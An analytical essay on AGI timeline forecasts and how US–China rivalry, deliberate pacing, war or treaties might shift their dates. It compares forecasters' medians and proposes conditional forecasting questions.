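AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave medians for the Automated Coder of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from his colleague Eli Lifland. A reader commenting on the August update quoted Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI as November 2028 and pointed out that his median for the superhuman researcher was a month later. That order makes little sense, because TED-AI, which matches the top experts at everything, should already be able to do AI research. Differences of a month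 or two in these forecasts mean very little.

The dates moved again in November, mainly because METR had found that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4%. They now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author.

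Others who read the same evidence are less sure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured the automation of AI research at one company. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields, and METR's findings aren't evidence either way. This is a good objection to the TED-AI forecast but a much weaker one to the superhuman researcher forecast.

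Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they expected this if it happened. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Forecast | Milestone | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
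| AI Futures Project, April | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Differed between authors |
| Kokotajlo, August | TED-AI | Median of November 2028 | As fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that AGI is on sale | Median of 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
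| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI is on sale | Median of 2047 | It happens before 2100 |

The project reworded the condition on its forecasts between August and November, and the new wording means something different. It makes those forecasts largely by extending current trends, so they describe present conditions continuing with nothing new to slow AI down. The November wording fits that better than August's "as fast as is technically feasible", which taken literally describes a world faster than today's, in which a government might give every chip in the country to one laboratory. The November wording doesn't make clear how to treat war, since a blockade of Taiwan would slow AI down without being a deliberate slowdown.

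The institute's question doesn't exclude war, treaties or crash programmes, so panelists had to allow for them. It also requires AGI to be commercially available. If a government built AGI and kept it secret, TED-AI might exist for years before the institute's panel had a commercial system to vote on. Rivalry could therefore bring TED-AI forward while delaying the institute's milestone.

### Do the conditions explain the gap?

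Kokotajlo's August median and the expert panel's are about 21 years apart. Part of this gap could come from slowdowns that one of the forecasts leaves out, and the size of that part has now been estimated.

Macroscopic Ventures commissioned forecasters at the Swift Centre to estimate how long deliberate "pacing" might delay TED-AI. Pacing includes both government orders and voluntary restraint by companies. In December, Oscar reported in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that the panel gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. The median delay was about four months, and the mean was about eight because a few scenarios had very long delays. When Oscar added these delays to the November forecasts, the median dates became seven to nine months later.

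The same adjustment would move Kokotajlo's August median from November 2028 to about the middle of 2029. The expert panel's median is also conditional, since it assumes the milestone arrives before 2100. Experts gave that an 80% chance, so an overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% on their conditional curve (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between their 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, or about 2057. As before, this is only approximate because the figures are medians across a panel. Removing both conditions widens the gap between the two medians from 21 years to about 28.

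The definitions don't explain much of the gap either. TED-AI has to match the best human experts, while the institute's AGI has to beat only a 90th-percentile professional. Kokotajlo therefore expects a more skilled system two decades sooner. The institute's requirements on cost, sale and agreement could add some years but are unlikely to add 20. Unless its experts expect far longer slowdowns than the Swift panel does, most of the gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

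The institute's panel may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The survey also came six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so the panel might give earlier dates today.

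### What did the pacing panel disagree about?

The Swift forecasters disagreed most about China. Some thought it would catch up quickly if the United States slowed down alone, and the forecasters also differed on whether the two governments could reach a deal. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. The panel put the chance of a one-year delay at 19%, so these estimates imply a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay.

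If fear of China rules out a long pause, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*, rivalry leads to earlier AGI without making any developer work faster.

Oscar assumed that pacing was equally likely whether AI was close or far away, but he expects that longer timelines would make it more likely because governments would have time to pass laws. Shorter timelines would be more frightening, though, which would tend to make pacing more likely. The panel split on whether government orders would cause even one month's delay, with four forecasters putting the chance at 25–30% and four at 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect AI sooner.

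The assumption matters most for the earliest dates. Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without pacing, and count only delays of at least a year. If 19% of those arrivals are delayed, the chance falls to 40.5%. If governments have too little time to act, so that only 10% are delayed, it falls to 45%. A forecaster who applied the same average delay to every future would then underestimate the chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

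The Swift estimate covers only one kind of interference. A full forecast also has to include war and sabotage, which could delay AI much longer, and a national crash programme, which could speed it up.

### A forecast with four futures

The simplest way to account for rivalry is with a mixture. The forecaster lists possible futures that don't overlap, gives each a weight, and estimates the chance of AGI by a chosen year in each. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

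| Future | Weight | Chance of AGI by 2032 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| All-out national push | 20% | 65% | 13 points |
| Verified slowdown | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| War | 15% | 25% | 3.75 points |
| Total | 100% | | 42.5% |

An all-out push makes AGI by 2032 more likely, but the overall chance is 42.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points below the 50% chance under present trends. The push adds 3 points, the slowdown subtracts 6.75 and war subtracts 3.75.

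A verified slowdown is hardly an effect of rivalry, so it helps to remove it and add its 15% to present trends, which makes the overall chance 49.25%. Rivalry speeds AI up considerably in a fifth of futures, but it slightly lowers the overall chance because it also makes war possible.

Worse relations would change the weights too. If distrust moved 10 percentage points from the verified slowdown to war, the total chance of AGI would rise from 42.5% to 44.5%, because in this example a war is less effective than a treaty at stopping AI. If the 10 points came from present trends instead, the total would fall to 40%. So a forecaster who says rivalry is getting worse also has to say what would have happened otherwise.

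This kind of mixing works for probabilities but not for dates. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving in 2050, the average date would be 2040, a year in which it wouldn't arrive. A ten-year slowdown, as in Plan A, creates this kind of split.

The two sets of inputs can also come from different people. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. This suggests asking geopolitical forecasters for the weight of each future and AI specialists for the speed of progress within it, which is roughly what Oscar's adjustment did. Its weak point is that the two inputs are linked, since the chance of a treaty or a war depends partly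 on how fast AI is improving.

### Where do forecasters go wrong?

A forecast can easily count competition twice. One method in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* starts with how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made them twice as fast. He subtracts 1 from this factor, so that no speedup counts as zero, and assumes the result doubles every five months. He expects the Automated Coder when programmers are 20 times as fast. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts its arrival around May 2028.

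That five-month figure rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff between September 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic was already competing with OpenAI and Google in those months, and people in Washington were already talking about a race with China, so the trend includes any speed that these rivalries added. Someone who made the trend 10% faster "because of the race" would get 19 months, but would count the race twice. The adjustment would be right only if rivalry intensified, for example through a crash programme that hasn't started yet. If rivalry eased, the trend would give dates that are too early.

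Slowdowns can be double-counted as well. Some Swift forecasters thought existing safety measures might already have guaranteed a month's delay. If those measures were in place while the trend was forming, the trend already includes part of that delay.

Treating a race as certain is a bigger mistake. In the mixture, a forecaster who gives the all-out push a weight of 100% gets 65% instead of 42.5%. Scenarios encourage this mistake because a story can follow only one path. The Chinese national push that *AI 2027* placed in mid-2026 still hasn't happened, which is a good reason to weight such a push well below 100%.

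Who is ahead doesn't determine when AGI will arrive, although some people also infer the date from it. Suppose an American company is on course for AGI in December 2030 and a Chinese one for June 2031, and then the gap shrinks to two months. If the Chinese company has sped up by four months, the first AGI still arrives in December 2030. If the American company has lost four months to an accident, the first AGI arrives in April 2031. News reports would say in both cases that the race had tightened. A Chinese speedup would make the first AGI arrive earlier only if it exceeded six months and put the Chinese company in the lead.

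### Can a forecast change the race?

Forecasts of early AGI can make officials hurry, and there is some evidence that they have. Transformer reports that fear of AGI, and of what its first owner could do, partly drove the Biden administration to restrict China's access to chips. It cites a WIRED investigation that traced the key work on export controls to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and in the White House. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford.

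The first broad controls came before belief in imminent AGI spread among senior officials, so early forecasts probably did more to strengthen and justify the policy than to start it. Transformer's account also does not show an official choosing a policy because of a particular published arrival date.

A survey experiment could measure the effect more directly. Researchers could give some officials a forecast of AGI in 2028 and others a forecast of AGI in 2040. Half of each group would read a description of China as a rival in a race, and the other half would read about China as a country adopting AI in its factories. Researchers would then ask all the officials how much safety testing they would give up for speed. If the early date changed the answers only among officials who had read about a race, the date alone wouldn't be enough to make them hurry.

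The published date may not be the forecaster's own best estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept 2027 in the story, partly because changing it would have been annoying.

How much the loop between forecasts and policy matters depends on its strength. Suppose new evidence brings the expected date forward by 12 months. Suppose also that for every month the forecast moves, governments hurry enough to bring AGI forward by another 0.2 months. Forecasters notice, governments respond again, and the total shift comes to

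12 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 15 months

With a response of 0.6, it would be 30 months. The lower figure seems more realistic because most ways a government could speed up AI save only weeks or months.

Forecasts of early arrival can also lead people to slow development. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions", and uses this to argue for aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. If each month by which forecasts moved earlier led to half a month of delay, the 12-month shift would shrink to 8 months (12 ÷ 1.5). A forecast can therefore help prevent what it predicts, so a date that turns out too early isn't always a sign of bad forecasting.

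Jurkovic suggests lobbying the companies and the state of California first. The Swift forecasters thought states were more likely than the federal government to try to pace AI development, but less able to cause a major delay. Federal action would need the president's support or a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress. Warnings of an early date may therefore produce many attempts to slow AI down but little delay.

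In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, but if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China. The speed of American development would then depend on American estimates of Chinese progress, which have the same weaknesses as past estimates of Soviet missiles.

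### Do forecasters have a reason to say "soon"?

Company leaders gain from predicting early dates, which attract investors and make their requests to governments sound urgent. But Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months he studied. What they said would happen in six months generally happened in six to eighteen. They also know what their unreleased models can do, so ignoring them because of their interests would be a mistake. But Todd tested only predictions of short-term progress, so his results aren't evidence that the same people are right about AGI or about China's intentions.

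The AI Futures Project has a different interest: it wants a pause, and an early date makes a pause more urgent. Its forecasters accept that they may have been unknowingly biased when they chose their model's inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw those of a simplified model before settling some of his inputs. Against this, Kokotajlo moved his dates later while writing *AI 2027*, even though an earlier date would have made the story more alarming. Mowshowitz, who also thinks the world needs more time, worries that some people have overreacted to METR's report.

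Forecasters with nothing to gain can still be wrong. The general public has no product to sell, but in Todd's comparison it underestimated AI progress about as badly as the superforecasters did. A forecaster's interests are a reason to check the method behind a date and the condition it depends on, but their record on earlier forecasts with the same stated condition is a better test of their reliability.

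### Which questions would measure the effect of rivalry?

Few published forecasts include an estimate of how a specific change in relations between the United States and China would shift the date of AGI. In August, a reader of the AI Futures Project asked for regular forecasts of AI policy alongside its forecasts of the technology, and the Swift panel has since provided part of this. The project's model can now also estimate how policies that cut the compute available for AI development would change its forecast dates.

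The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, as Brandt and Segal describe in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*. According to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 53% of them thought that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. More than 60% expected the same if a government nationalised a leading laboratory, and 43% expected it from a binding treaty. These questions are close to the ones a forecast of arrival dates needs, but they were about who would have advanced AI rather than when it would arrive, and a war could leave it in fewer hands while delaying it by years.

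Two pairs of questions would fill most of the gap. Both pairs use the superhuman AI researcher as the milestone. They should count secret systems if reliable evidence emerges later, since a national project might never release what it builds.

1. Will a superhuman AI researcher exist by the end of 2032 if, before 2028, the United States and China sign an agreement that limits AI training and allows inspections? Will it exist by then if they don't?
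2. Will a superhuman AI researcher exist by the end of 2032 if, before 2028, either government puts at least half of its country's AI compute under a single national project? Will it exist by then if neither does?

A war question could take the same form, with a blockade of Taiwan lasting at least three months as the condition.

The difference between the two answers in a pair reflects both the event's effect and the conditions that make the event likely. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance of AGI by a given date if there is an agreement and 50% if there isn't, a difference of 30 percentage points. The two governments would probably sign only if AI already looked dangerously close. In those futures, the chance without an agreement might have been 70%, so the agreement's real effect would be 50 points. For a national project, the difference would overstate the effect. A government is most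 likely to start one when AGI already seems near, so some of the difference would come from progress that would have happened anyway.

The Swift panel avoided this problem by estimating the delay directly. But those estimates can't be scored, because nobody will observe when TED-AI would have arrived without pacing. One question in each pair can be scored, because one of the two conditions will have come true by 2028 and the milestone will have arrived or not by 2033. A panel could answer the paired questions and also estimate the delay, and forecasters who did well on the questions that can be scored would deserve more trust on the delay.
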